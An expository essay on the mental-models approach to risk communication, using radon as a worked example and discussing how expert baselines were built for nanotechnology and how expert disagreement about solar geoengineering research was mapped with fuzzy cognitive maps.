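# Mental-models studies of emerging technologies on which experts disagree

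## The mental-models method and the two things it takes for granted

Risk communication is the exchange of information that helps people make a good decision about a possible harm, such as whether to test a house for a radioactive gas or support a waste store near their town. The mental-models approach is a procedure for working out what that information should be. A mental model here means a person's beliefs about what causes what in some area. Researchers compare lay people's mental models with an account drawn from experts, look for the differences that would change somebody's decision, and write a message about them.

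A group at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models approach in the 1990s. The standard manual is *Risk Communication* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2002), a book by four members of the group, who recommend using it as "a field guide rather than a cookbook". Researchers have since applied the approach to vaccines, breast implants, river floods, illegal drugs and dozens of other subjects. The science on most of these subjects was reasonably settled, and most people had at least some idea of what they were. Researchers cannot count on either condition when a technology is still developing. They have nevertheless applied all or parts of the approach to nanotechnology, carbon capture and storage, solar geoengineering, nuclear waste and synthetic biology. Anyone who wants to explain the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence now faces some of the same difficulties.

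### The five steps, with radon as the example

The Carnegie Mellon group used radon as a main test case. Radon is a colourless, odourless radioactive gas that comes from uranium in the ground, seeps into houses and raises the risk of lung cancer. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts ranked indoor radon near the top of 31 environmental problems, while the public ranked it much lower in opinion polls of the time (Bostrom 1997, *Risk Perceptions*).

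Researchers start with the expert baseline, the account of the hazard against which they will compare lay beliefs. It is usually an influence diagram, a chart of factors joined by arrows. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023) define an arrow as running from one factor to another when knowing the first should change your prediction of the second. (Kara Morgan is not Granger Morgan, the book's first author.) A simple diagram for radon has four factors: the inflow of gas from the soil, the ventilation of the house, the concentration of radon in the indoor air, and the chance of lung cancer. Arrows run from inflow and ventilation to concentration, and from concentration to lung cancer.

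A working diagram has many more factors, and no single expert needs to have all of them in mind. In *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, Morgan and colleagues describe drawing the diagram as a creative act that forces specialists to reflect on the structure of their own field. They also warn that experts know far more than a householder needs. The diagram includes only what is relevant to the decision the message will inform, which here is whether to test the house and what to do about a bad result.

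The next step is to hold open interviews with members of the intended audience. The interviewer needs a nearly finished diagram beforehand, because it supplies the list of topics to cover. But the aim, according to Morgan and colleagues in the chapter *Mental Models Interviews*, is to get people talking as much as possible while giving them as little as possible of anyone else's ideas or vocabulary. The radon interviews revealed an unexpected belief that radon is a lasting contaminant, like the toxic materials at an abandoned industrial site. In fact, half of any quantity of radon decays in just under four days, so less than one per cent of the original gas is left a month after the inflow stops. In terms of the toy diagram, these householders had the arrow from concentration to cancer but were missing the one that matters for action, from today's inflow to the concentration in the air. Someone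 who thinks radon contamination is permanent has little reason to buy a test kit, since a bad result would mean the house was spoiled for good.

Interviews with a few people can reveal that a belief exists but give a poor idea of how common it is. In the third step, the researchers therefore turn what the interviewees said into questions for a structured survey, which they give to a larger sample.

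By the fourth step, drafting the message, researchers usually have a list of more gaps and errors than a brochure can hold, so the step consists mostly of choosing which to address. *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, a chapter by Morgan and colleagues, recommends choosing the facts that would change the most people's decisions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that six householders in ten think radon contamination is permanent, and that half of those would test their homes if they learned it wasn't. Including that fact would change three decisions in ten. If nine in ten can't name the element that radon decays into, but none of them would act differently if they could, the brochure can leave the element out.

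The last step is to test the draft. Experts check it for accuracy, and members of the audience say what they are thinking as they read it, which shows where they get lost or misinterpret a sentence. The group's radon work appears in two companion papers. *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) covers the design of the brochures, and *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compares three brochures using thinking aloud, problem solving and a true-false test on which readers could also mark how unsure they were. Authors count the steps differently. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff also count five, but do not treat the survey as a separate step, and *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) lists four.

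*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* (Boase and colleagues, 2017) searched the literature up to early 2014 and found more than a hundred papers that applied the approach, but only 12 that wrote a message and tested it. The review's abstract describes all 12 as tests against a control, but its detailed count lists a control in eight and random assignment in five. All 12 reported some benefit, most often in what readers knew afterwards. Gains in knowledge are rather easy to show, because the same researchers tend to write both the message and the questions. Measuring knowledge can also miss a health benefit. In a trial of a video on sexually transmitted disease, young women who watched it learned no more than women who got other materials, yet clinical tests six months later found disease about twice as often in the comparison group. Conversely, a message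 on food risk tested in *Testing a new communication about food risk and benefit* (White, Boase and colleagues) left readers better informed a week later but made no difference to their attitudes or intentions.

This last step is even harder for large technologies. A householder can buy a radon test, but nobody decides alone whether a government launches a nuclear-powered spacecraft. Boase and colleagues note that when Maharik and Fischhoff tested a message about such spacecraft, they had to measure attitudes because there was no behaviour to measure, and the message did not change attitudes significantly more than the control did.

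### Does the comparison treat lay people as deficient?

The mental-models method compares public beliefs with an expert diagram, so it seems bound to count every difference as a mistake. Boase and colleagues say openly that the approach assumes the expert model is technically more accurate. Schlag (2006), in *Expert and Lay Representations of GM Food*, objected to what follows from this assumption. Schlag interviewed experts on genetically modified food and ran focus groups with lay people, using the Carnegie Mellon approach alongside a rival theory from social psychology. The lay participants talked a great deal about trust and "messing with nature". Schlag argued that these concerns are a way of understanding food rather than faulty knowledge, that scientific information alone cannot answer them, and that an approach offering mainly information is top-down.

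The method's developers reject this description, and have long argued against the "deficit model", the habit of blaming every public disagreement with scientists on public ignorance. In the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan and colleagues attribute most communication failures to communicators who never found out what their audience knew or needed. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff add that the interviews correct the experts too. In Kenya, farmers were refusing to use a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses and could have reduced foodborne illness. Interviews revealed that the farmers refused because shoppers feared the chemical and did not want to buy the treated birds, which the experts had not known. When interviews turn up such a factor, researchers are supposed to add it to the diagram and, if necessary, bring in a scientist who knows about it.

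This reply works for the shoppers' fear, which affects whether anybody uses the dip and so belongs in a diagram of what reduces illness. An objection to tampering with nature is harder to place, because it is a reason for refusing to judge the matter by illness alone, not a cause of illness or of anything else in the diagram. Researchers could redraw the diagram around a wider set of outcomes, but under the 2002 procedure they substantially complete it before they design the interview, so they would find out late that they had chosen the wrong outcome. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff's version is less prone to this problem because it begins by asking the audience about its goals.

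Researchers also can't simply treat every difference between lay and expert views as a legitimate point of view. Bostrom describes people who say they can feel the electric field when they walk under a power line. Bostrom concludes that this is probably a misconception rather than a disagreement about circumstances, because very strong fields do produce a sensation but people rarely encounter them in daily life. To make that judgment, a researcher needs an expert account that they have good reason to trust.

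Another complaint is about scale. A correspondent in *The Limits of Science Communication?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, doubted that such close contact between scientists and their audience could ever reach the general public or cope with global risks. That objection to the method seems to me only half right, because the close contact is with a sample and the finished message can go to anyone. The objection is stronger where groups' beliefs differ so much that one message won't serve them all.

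### The two assumptions

According to the book, sound risk communication requires understanding both the risk and what the audience already believes about it. This approach assumes that experts can agree on a diagram and that lay people already hold beliefs for an interviewer to elicit.

Radon met the condition about experts well enough, but a new technology gives experts less to agree on. In Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough*, Fischhoff (2019) points out that where the science is incomplete, risk analysis relies on expert judgment, which is often good if the experts get prompt feedback. Weather forecasters soon learn whether it rained, and when they give a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. Experts on gene editing or self-driving cars will wait years for comparable feedback. Until then, they may agree and still be wrong,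 and when they disagree, they have no such feedback to settle the question.

The condition about lay beliefs was less certain to hold from the start. Bostrom cites a survey in which 39 per cent of people in Georgia, and 60 per cent of non-white residents, had never heard of radon. But somebody who has never heard of radon still knows about houses, gases and poisons, and will reason from those. The less a technology resembles anything familiar, the greater the danger that the interviewer collects pseudo-opinions, which are answers people make up on the spot because they were asked.

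Experts can disagree in several ways, and some do more damage to a study than others. They may disagree about which factors belong in the diagram. Bostrom gives the example of what counts as harm. An assessor who counts only cancers will set different priorities from one who also counts damage to ecosystems. Experts may also agree on the factors but disagree about the direction of an effect. An extractor fan clears radon from a room, but it also lowers the indoor air pressure and can pull more gas out of the soil, so two engineers might give the arrow from the fan to the radon level opposite signs. Or they may agree on the direction but disagree about the size, as when they extrapolate from uranium miners, who breathed large doses, to families, who breathe small ones.

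Finally, experts may agree on every number but differ over values or definitions. For example, one hazard might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, while another is certain to kill two. The expected loss is one death for the first and two for the second, so an expert who ranks hazards by expected loss worries more about the second, while one who ranks them by the worst possible outcome worries more about the first. Fischhoff found a similar split between experts and the public over nuclear power. Both thought the death toll in a typical year was low, but the public gave more weight to what could happen in a very bad year.

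Disputes about the size of an effect are the easiest to handle, because the arrows in the diagram stay the same and the message can give a range. If experts disagree about the direction of an effect, researchers can't tell people whether an action helps. If they disagree about which factors belong in the diagram, researchers have no standard for judging the interviews, since a remark that is wrong by one expert's diagram may be correct by another's. More research may not settle a dispute about values. For contested topics, Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin advise including experts with opposing views on the panel and promising them confidentiality so that they can depart from the norms of their field. This reveals the disagreement but doesn't give researchers a single diagram.

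### Where the assumptions fail

*The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) discusses adaptations of the method for emerging technologies, and the five technologies here need different ones.

Nuclear waste is the mildest case. People have many beliefs about it, often strong ones, so interviews can draw on plenty of material. Experts agree only partly. Engineers can map how buried material might escape, but scientists disagree about how serious the danger is. Bostrom reports a study by Barke and Jenkins-Smith in which life scientists judged radioactive waste riskier than scientists in other fields did, and university scientists tended to see more risk than those working as business consultants.

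Carbon capture and storage means separating carbon dioxide at a power station or factory and injecting it deep underground. Here the assumption about lay beliefs fails almost completely. Few people had heard of the technology at the time of the first interviews, so researchers tried measures such as reading interviewees a briefing aloud. Experts agree fairly well on the physical diagram, but less on whether the technology should have a large role. Fischhoff notes that people can like the idea of keeping carbon dioxide out of the air and still oppose capture at coal plants because they fear cleaner coal would make destructive mining more acceptable.

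Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, was nearly as unfamiliar to the public in the 2000s. Experts disagreed mainly about how large the risks were. They could list ways a particle might reach a lung or a river, but for many materials they had few measurements of how much would get there or what it would do.

Laypeople have few beliefs about synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, but they do have some, which they borrow from what they think of genetic modification. Disagreement among experts is a more serious problem for the method. Much of the work is dual-use, meaning it can do harm as well as good, and specialists disagree about how easily someone could misuse it.

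Both assumptions fail badly for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, usually with particles in the stratosphere. Most people have no settled view of it. Experts broadly expect it to lower average temperatures but disagree about how large its regional effects would be, which political consequences belong in the diagram, whether research on it would weaken or strengthen the will to cut emissions, and whether anyone has the right to try it. Some researchers have responded by having experts draw fuzzy cognitive maps, which are causal diagrams whose arrows each have a sign and a strength, so that readers can see where each disagreement lies.

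## How nanotechnology researchers built an expert baseline

Experts on engineered nanoparticles, particles deliberately made smaller than about 100 nanometres, had far less evidence to draw on than experts on radon, who had decades of studies of uranium miners. Fatisson, Nadeau and colleagues (2013), in *A Pilot Study Towards Ranking Occupational Health Risk Factors*, counted 401 publications on the toxicity of these particles from 2001 to 2005, and 4,542 from 2006 to 2011. Manufacturers did not wait for the results, and by 2008 three or four new consumer nanotechnology products were reaching the market every week, according to an inventory the paper cites. Researchers who wanted an expert baseline in those years had to find a substitute for the missing toxicology, and every substitute had drawbacks.

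### Diagrams without numbers

The most direct substitute was to ask the people working on the materials. Kara Morgan (2005), in *Development of a Preliminary Framework for Informing the Risk Analysis*, called the safety assessment of products containing nanoparticles "a very poorly structured problem". Scientists in related fields had studied very fine airborne particles and the debris that medical devices shed inside the body. But engineered particles might behave so differently that extrapolating from those studies would add uncertainty. Morgan thought a full understanding could take years or decades.

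Nanotechnology researchers had some experience of which properties of a particle might make it more dangerous. Morgan interviewed them and organized what they knew using the usual framework of a risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how dangerous a substance is and how much of it people take in, then combine the two. Morgan wanted to help decide which research to do first and to give analysts a structure to which they could add new results. This is the first step of the mental-models method, but Morgan did it for risk assessors and research planners rather than to prepare a public message.

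The researchers produced a set of influence diagrams. Flari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2011) note in *Expert judgment based multi-criteria decision model to address uncertainties in risk assessment* that Morgan called the diagrams preliminary because no data supported the proposed links. Nobody could use them to predict how much risk a given particle posed.

In an invented example, a manufacturer halves the size of a particle, and workers inhale the same number of particles as before. Smaller particles pass more easily through the lining of the lung, so each loose particle is twice as likely to reach the blood. But smaller particles also clump together more, and the clumps are too big to get through. If 80 per cent of the old particles stayed loose and 30 per cent of the new ones do, the number reaching the blood falls by a quarter (0.3 × 2 = 0.6, against 0.8 before). If 60 per cent of the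 new ones stay loose, it rises by half, to 1.2. The factors and arrows are the same in both cases, so an expert could have the whole diagram right and still not know whether the new product is safer.

An interviewer can still take a list of topics from a diagram like this, and a research manager can see from it that somebody should measure clumping. The diagram is much less help for writing a message, because a worker who asks whether the new product calls for a better mask needs to know which of the two effects is larger.

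Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, often as probabilities, is a limited remedy because it does not give experts knowledge they lack. Flari and colleagues describe an attempt by Tervonen and colleagues to sort five nanomaterials into five classes of environmental risk, from very low to extreme, but the data were too imprecise to assign each material to a single class.

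### The experts were not one group

Researchers who rely on interviews also have to choose which experts to interview. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) showed how much that choice could matter. It was an opinion survey rather than a mental-models study, so it measured how much risk experts saw, not what they thought caused it. Between June and November 2010, 404 experts in the United States and Canada answered: 180 scientists and engineers who developed nanomaterials, 121 who studied their effects on health and the environment, and 103 who worked on them in government agencies, mostly regulators.

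Among the developers, 61 per cent thought the benefits of nanotechnology would greatly outweigh the risks, compared with 44 per cent of the health and environmental scientists and 28 per cent of the regulators. The regulators were the most likely to answer "don't know", at 23 per cent, about twice the share among developers. Only 16 per cent of the developers who received the survey answered it, compared with about a third of the other two groups. Beaudrie and colleagues attribute the developers' low response rate to out-of-date addresses, but if enthusiasts were more inclined to reply, the real gap in optimism could be smaller.

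The groups also disagreed about whether nanomaterials posed new and uncertain risks that existing tests could not detect. Developers were the least likely to think so, and regulators were the most likely. This disagreement affects the baseline because an expert who thinks a nanoparticle is much like any other particle of the same substance can reuse the diagram for that substance, while one who thinks its small size changes its behaviour has to add factors and may doubt the existing arrows.

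Recruiting equal numbers from each group would do less to balance a panel than one might expect. Beaudrie and colleagues also asked the experts to rate the risk of 14 particular uses and situations, and combined the answers into an index. An expert's group explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in this index. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming bell-shaped distributions, suggests that a randomly chosen regulator would see more risk than a randomly chosen developer about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

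Individual attitudes explained far more. The full statistical model accounted for 39 per cent of the variation, and the largest addition, about 15 percentage points, came from how risky the experts considered ten other things, such as nuclear power, pesticides and vaccines. Experts who favoured precaution in regulation also saw more risk, as did those who thought the risks were new and uncertain. These last two findings are not very surprising, since somebody who already thinks nanoparticles are dangerous has good reason to want precaution, and the survey can't show which attitude came first. Job titles are a poor guide for anyone assembling a panel to cover the range of opinion, because two toxicologists picked at random will usually differ more than the average toxicologist and the average regulator do.

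On average, the three groups ranked the 14 situations in much the same order of risk, with nanomaterials in computer chips as the least risky, but regulators tended to give higher ratings than developers. It would therefore have been easier to agree on which uses deserved more concern than on how much concern any of them deserved.

Studies that compared experts with the public gave contradictory results. Technology Law Source's *New European Public Perception Survey* (2007) describes a survey of 375 lay people and 46 experts in which lay people in Germany and Switzerland saw more risk than the experts did. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007) reports that Dietram Scheufele and colleagues found the opposite in the United States when they compared a household telephone survey with answers from 363 leading nanotechnology scientists and engineers. The scientists worried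 more than the public about unknown effects on health and the environment. Scheufele explained that the scientists were saying nobody had done the research, not that they had found problems.

Both findings can be true, because an expert may think the most likely outcome is harmless and still be troubled that no one has checked. In *Opinion on Nanotechnology* (2008), a survey of 177 American nanotechnology researchers, respondents on average saw the greatest risks and the least adequate existing rules in public health and the environment. A message that experts are either more relaxed or less relaxed than the public would hide the difference between expecting harm and wanting evidence.

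The European researchers also surveyed companies, and 65 per cent of those that replied carried out no risk assessment where nanoparticles were involved. The researchers warned that experts who see little risk may not start the assessments the public expects. A baseline drawn up by confident developers could therefore be hard to correct, since they would see little need for the data that might prove them wrong.

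### Combining the diagrams

Researchers have to combine the experts' different diagrams into one. In a hypothetical example, an engineer, a toxicologist and a regulator each diagram the risk to a factory worker. All three draw an arrow from the dust released to the amount inhaled, and another from the amount inhaled to lung inflammation. The engineer adds an arrow from clumping to the amount inhaled, the toxicologist adds one from the particle's coating to inflammation, and the regulator adds one from staff training to the dust released.

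The baseline has five arrows if the researcher merges all three experts' diagrams, but only two if the researcher keeps just the arrows that all three drew. A worker who mentions only those two arrows knows 40 per cent of the larger baseline and all of the smaller one. A worker who says that the coating makes the difference is right according to the larger baseline but off-topic according to the smaller one. Any "knowledge gap" the researcher reports therefore depends partly on the choice of baseline, as well as on what the workers believe.

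Merging all the experts' claims into one chart preserves minority opinions, such as a lone toxicologist's, which may turn out to be right when the technology is new. But the chart doesn't show whether one expert or all of them proposed an arrow. It can also contain contradictory claims, with one expert's arrow pointing up and another's pointing down, which makes it hard to count any lay belief as wrong.

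Keeping only the arrows that all the experts agree on gives a firmer standard, but they tend to agree on obvious things, such as that more dust in the air means more dust in the lungs. This standard leaves out whatever is new about the technology, which is probably what the audience wants to know about. Researchers on solar geoengineering have tried averaging across experts, which avoids the choice between keeping all the arrows and keeping some, but requires every expert to put a number on every arrow.

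A better compromise for nanotechnology would have been to merge all the experts' diagrams and label each arrow with the number and type of experts who drew it. This takes little extra work, and it lets the interviewer discuss a disputed arrow with participants instead of using it to mark their answers right or wrong.

### Taking the diagram from the literature

Some researchers built their diagrams from published studies so that they didn't have to choose experts. Fatisson and colleagues, who wanted to protect workers, praised Morgan's framework but thought it needed extending after eight years of new research. They listed every risk factor they found in the literature from 2001 to 2011 and sorted the factors into particle properties, exposure routes and harmful effects. They then searched again for reported links between the factors. Their final network had eight groups of factors, with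 thicker arrows for links that more studies had reported.

This has an advantage over interviews, because a sceptical reader can look up the studies behind each arrow. But Fatisson and colleagues warn against treating an arrow's thickness as a measure of its importance. Scientists could measure a particle's size under a microscope much more easily than they could follow clumping as it happened, so they published more about size. An arrow may be thick only because laboratories had the right instruments. In the earlier example of the shrinking particle, the answer depended on clumping, so a communicator who trusted the thicker arrow could have reached the wrong conclusion.

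A literature search will also bring in anything that matches its definition. Smita, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nanoparticles in the environment*, built a cause-and-effect diagram from research published between 2000 and 2010, and included natural particles and combustion soot as well as manufactured particles. Their account therefore links forest fires and cooking stoves to brown clouds over South Asia, and those clouds to melting glaciers, a weaker monsoon and poor harvests. Evidence about soot does little to show whether a particle in a sunscreen is safe. Even a harm that researchers have linked to a manufactured material may have little to do with its size. Smita and colleagues point out that certain carbon nanotubes can cause mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, because they interact with cells much as asbestos does, not because they are less than 100 nanometres wide.

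Smita and colleagues regarded their diagram as a starting point. It came out of HENVINET, a European project that had used such diagrams with expert panels on other pollutants to find out where scientists agreed and where knowledge was missing. No panel had yet assessed the nanoparticle diagram when it was published, so it shows which links authors have reported but not which ones other scientists would reject.

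### Using a decision tool as the expert diagram

Malsch, Subramanian and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing mental models of prospective users*, took a different shortcut by using the design of software they were helping to build as their expert diagram. The software, SUNDS, is meant to guide companies and regulators through decisions about nanotechnology products. Its simpler level has six modules, three on benefits (environmental, economic and social) and three on risks (to the public and the environment, to workers and to consumers). A more advanced level has another six and requires much more data.

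Malsch and colleagues adapted the mental-models procedure by comparing this diagram with the beliefs of managers, regulators, insurers and researchers instead of a lay audience. They took the idea of measuring the comparison from *Cognitive Mapping Tools* (Wood, Bostrom and colleagues, 2012), a review of ways to chart people's beliefs. The review proposes three measures: completeness, similarity and specificity. Malsch and colleagues give no formulas, so the definitions in the following example are just one reasonable way to make the measures precise.

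In a hypothetical example, an expert diagram of workplace risk contains ten factors. Four are general (dust release, exposure, particle properties and health effects) and six are detailed (ventilation, mask fit, clumping, coating, surface area and lung inflammation). A factory manager mentions dust release, exposure, health effects, ventilation and mask fit. An inspector mentions exposure, particle properties, health effects, mask fit, coating and lung inflammation.

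- Completeness is the share of the expert factors that a person mentions. The manager scores 5 out of 10, or 50 per cent, and the inspector 60 per cent.
- Similarity is the number of factors two people have in common, divided by the number that at least one of them mentions. The manager and the inspector share three (exposure, health effects and mask fit) out of eight, which gives 37.5 per cent.
- Specificity is the share of a person's factors that are detailed. The manager scores 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent, and the inspector 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent.

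Using more than one measure is worthwhile because two people can each know half of the diagram with no overlap. But none of the measures, as defined, detects false beliefs. A person who mentioned all ten factors and got the direction of every effect wrong would still score 100 per cent for completeness.

Malsch and colleagues used only completeness and similarity, and they judged both from ratings instead of interviews about causes. They had already consulted prospective users in an initial survey, 27 telephone interviews and a workshop. In the final survey, 36 people rated how important each module's output was for decisions in their own work, and 35 replies were usable. They could not assess specificity because they had not asked anyone what they understood by the modules.

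About half of the respondents gave the top rating to each of the three simpler risk modules, while 14 to 23 per cent gave it to the benefit modules. Malsch and colleagues concluded that most users' mental models were incomplete and leaned towards risk. The groups differed most clearly on economic benefits, which 72 per cent of the industry respondents considered important but five of the ten regulators rated low. Somewhat unexpectedly, industry respondents also seemed more interested than regulators in the wider environmental and social assessments.

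The ratings are decent evidence of what users wanted from the software but weak evidence about their mental models, because the question was about their jobs. A regulator may understand that a product has economic benefits and still give that module a low rating because a different department is legally responsible for considering them. The low rating could then be mistaken for a gap in the regulator's knowledge.

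The baseline has two further problems. The branches of the SUNDS chart show which module belongs to which part of the software, not what affects what, and Malsch and colleagues acknowledge that they had a decision framework rather than a drawn influence diagram. They also say that their expert model was not independent, because they had based it on what prospective users said they needed. Most respondents to the final survey had already been interviewed or had attended a workshop where the team explained the tool. Even if their answers had matched the design perfectly, this might have shown only that the designers had listened well to users.

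### Narrowing the question

Flari and colleagues asked only about nanotechnology in food instead of seeking a baseline for nanotechnology in general, which let them be far more exact. They described 26 hypothetical products by ten characteristics each, such as particle size, whether the body could digest the particles, how long the particles stayed in the body and how many days a year someone would eat the product. They asked 53 specialists to pick and rank the five products that worried them least and the five that worried them most, and 21 completed the task.

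The researchers inferred the importance of each characteristic from the experts' rankings of products, without asking for it directly or asking for a probability of harm. Suppose one product contains very small particles that the body digests, and another contains larger particles that the body can't get rid of. An expert who is more worried about the second must be giving more weight to persistence than to size. If 14 of 21 experts ranked the products that way, the model would have to give persistence the greater weight for about two-thirds of experts. With many products and ten characteristics, a computer searches for the distribution of weights across experts that best reproduces all the rankings, so the result preserves the disagreement between them.

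Flari and colleagues tested the model on rankings they had held back, and on new products that a partly different group of experts invented and ranked at a workshop in York in May 2010. They describe its success as less than perfect but reasonably substantial. None of the other baselines here was tested as well. But the test shows only that the model can predict how experts will rank a product, and the experts had very little feedback on whether they were right. If they all overestimated the importance of particle size, the model would too.

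The narrow scope also depended on assumptions that would not hold for other uses. The researchers left the particles' chemical composition off the list because, they reasoned, no food company would knowingly add something acutely poisonous. That is reasonable for food, but a factory may well handle toxic metals. Building a complete set of baselines would require a separate exercise for each use, and Fatisson and colleagues had rejected a case-by-case approach as too slow.

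Even so, narrowing the topic seems the least harmful of these compromises when the audience faces a particular decision, such as whether to buy a food or wear a mask. It works less well for a debate about nanotechnology as a whole, for which no expert had a diagram. Surveys often asked people who had barely heard of nanotechnology about it in these general terms.

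## Mapping experts who disagree about solar geoengineering

Experts on nanoparticles mostly disagreed about how large the risks were. Experts on solar geoengineering also disagree about whether a given step would make the world safer or more dangerous. Few people want to put particles into the stratosphere soon, so for now the argument is mainly about whether scientists should study it.

Supporters of research argue that a government may one day deploy the technology anyway, and would do so less dangerously if it knew more. Opponents think research makes deployment more likely whether or not the world needs it, and that the prospect of a technical remedy weakens the will to cut emissions. Supporters reply that people who see scientists taking such a drastic measure seriously may become more worried about the climate and cut emissions faster. Two experts can therefore both draw an arrow from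 research to emission cuts but disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative.

Rothman, Aminpour and colleagues (2023) used fuzzy cognitive maps to chart this dispute in *Eliciting Mental Models for Understanding Reasoning for and Against Solar Geoengineering Research*. They worked only with experts and wrote no message for lay people, so the study corresponds to the first step of the mental-models procedure, but with a different tool.

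### From 256 publications to ten maps

The team searched a scholarly database and found 256 publications on stratospheric particles. They closely read the 59 that focused on arguments for or against research, and identified 22 concepts and 61 links between them. Some concepts were physical, such as global temperature, but many were political, such as the legitimacy of solar geoengineering as a policy option, or the strength of the "constituency" that would promote it regardless of need. At this stage each link had a direction but no sign or strength. Three experts tried out a draft.

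The participants supplied the signs and strengths in a survey. In a typical question, they rated how more laboratory research would affect the level of emission cuts, choosing one of seven answers from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase", or "I don't know". At the end of most groups of questions, they could add factors of their own.

This method produces comparable maps efficiently, since everybody answers questions about the same arrows. But the experts were filling in a diagram that somebody else had drawn, so an expert whose objection was missing from the 59 publications had to think of it unprompted, in the middle of a long questionnaire.

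The researchers assembled a pool of just over 250 scholars who had published on solar geoengineering. They added the initiators and first signatories of a call for an international agreement not to use the technology, to include opponents who had not published on it. Ten people completed both the survey and a follow-up interview. Seven worked in universities, two in nonprofit organizations and one in government.

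### How a map produces an answer

A fuzzy cognitive map gives each causal link a numerical strength, so it can be used to calculate how a change in one factor would affect the others. In an invented example, expert A thinks that research raises emission cuts with a strength of +0.8, and that emission cuts change the risk of harm to society with a strength of −0.8. The weight matrix is a table of these strengths, with a row for each cause and a column for each effect.

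| From | To research | To emission cuts | To risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Emission cuts | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The state vector lists the current value of each factor. If 0 means no change from today and 1 means a large increase, then more research with nothing else changed yet is (1, 0, 0). An update rule turns this list into the next one. The simplest of the three rules in *FCMpy* (2021), which describes software for such maps, is

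new value of factor *i* = *f*(sum over all factors *j* of the value of *j* × the weight from *j* to *i*).

If we leave out *f* for now and hold research at 1, emission cuts become 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 in the first round. In the second round, risk becomes 0.8 × −0.8 = −0.64. The values then stay the same, so in expert A's map, research lowers the risk.

The *f* is a squashing function, which keeps every value within fixed limits. Without one, values in a map with loops can grow without limit. The 61 links include a loop in which deployment affects how well people understand the technology, which affects how well governments manage research, which affects the strength of the constituency for deployment, which in turn affects deployment. For values between −1 and +1, the usual choice is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that barely changes small numbers and shrinks large ones to fit within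 those limits. It turns 0.8 into 0.66 and changes expert A's final figure for risk from −0.64 to −0.49.

A program repeats the update until the values stop changing or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. It needs the limit because some maps never settle and, as *Classification and Feature Transformation with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) shows, can instead cycle through the same states or behave chaotically. Other maps have only one resting point, and *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) notes that such a map ends there whatever values it starts from. If an analyst raises research only at the start and then lets the updates change it, research will make no difference to the final values of such a map, so the example holds research at 1 throughout.

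The choice of rule can reverse whether a map shows research raising or lowering risk, even when the expert's beliefs stay the same. Suppose expert A adds a direct arrow of +0.6 from research to risk, perhaps because field trials would alarm rival governments. The harmful and helpful effects now nearly cancel. Under the simplest rule, with the hyperbolic tangent, risk ends slightly up, at +0.07. Another rule in *FCMpy* adds each factor's own previous value to the sum before squashing it, and with that rule the same map ends with risk well down, at −0.68. Rothman and colleagues name the software they used, Mental Modeler, but not the rule or the squashing function.

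### What the ten experts thought

Four of the ten supported both small field trials and laboratory research, which included computer simulations and social science. Three supported only laboratory research, and three opposed both.

The study defined a small trial as one that changes the Earth's energy balance by about a millionth of a watt per square metre or less. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes it by roughly four watts. The physical effect of such a trial would be negligible, so the six opponents must have been worried about what it would lead to. One thought that trials would add little knowledge and a lot of false confidence. A few thought trials were necessary, but only after countries had agreed on international governance and shared funding. The study asked about current circumstances, so calling these people opponents is correct under its definition, but reporting only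 that six in ten experts oppose field trials would hide that some of them would accept trials under different conditions.

Participants who doubted that emission cuts and carbon removal alone could keep warming below 1.5 or 2 degrees tended to support laboratory research more strongly, but some who thought the targets were out of reach still opposed it. Most participants on each side expected that deployment without prior research would teach people a lot about the technology but leave society at greater risk. Only one participant expected such deployment to reduce the risk overall.

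The counts come from only ten participants, so they are weak evidence about experts in general, and Rothman and colleagues warn against generalizing from them. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, seven supporters would be compatible with anything from about a third to more than nine-tenths of experts supporting laboratory research. The sample was also not random, because it included only experts who were willing to fill in a long survey and then defend their answers to an interviewer.

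The researchers ran each map with more laboratory research, and then with more field research, to see whether the calculated risk went up or down. In every case the result matched the participant's stated attitude. The match is partly a product of the procedure, which makes it weaker evidence that the maps captured the experts' reasoning. In the interviews, the researchers had pointed out inconsistencies between the maps and the participants' overall views, and invited participants to change their maps. For field trials, the researchers report that the results matched "after suitable modifications". The paper would have been more informative if it had reported how many maps matched before the interviews and which arrows people changed.

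There is a reasonable case for letting experts revise their maps, since nobody can add up 61 links in their head and an expert who sees an absurd result may realize that they misread a question. It is harder to say whether the revised map is closer to what the expert believed beforehand. In *Waypoints on a Journey of Discovery*, Lynam, Mathevet and colleagues (2012) argue that people construct a mental model when a situation calls for one, and that the tool used to elicit it affects what researchers measure. If they are right, some of the arrows may represent beliefs that the expert formed during the interview.

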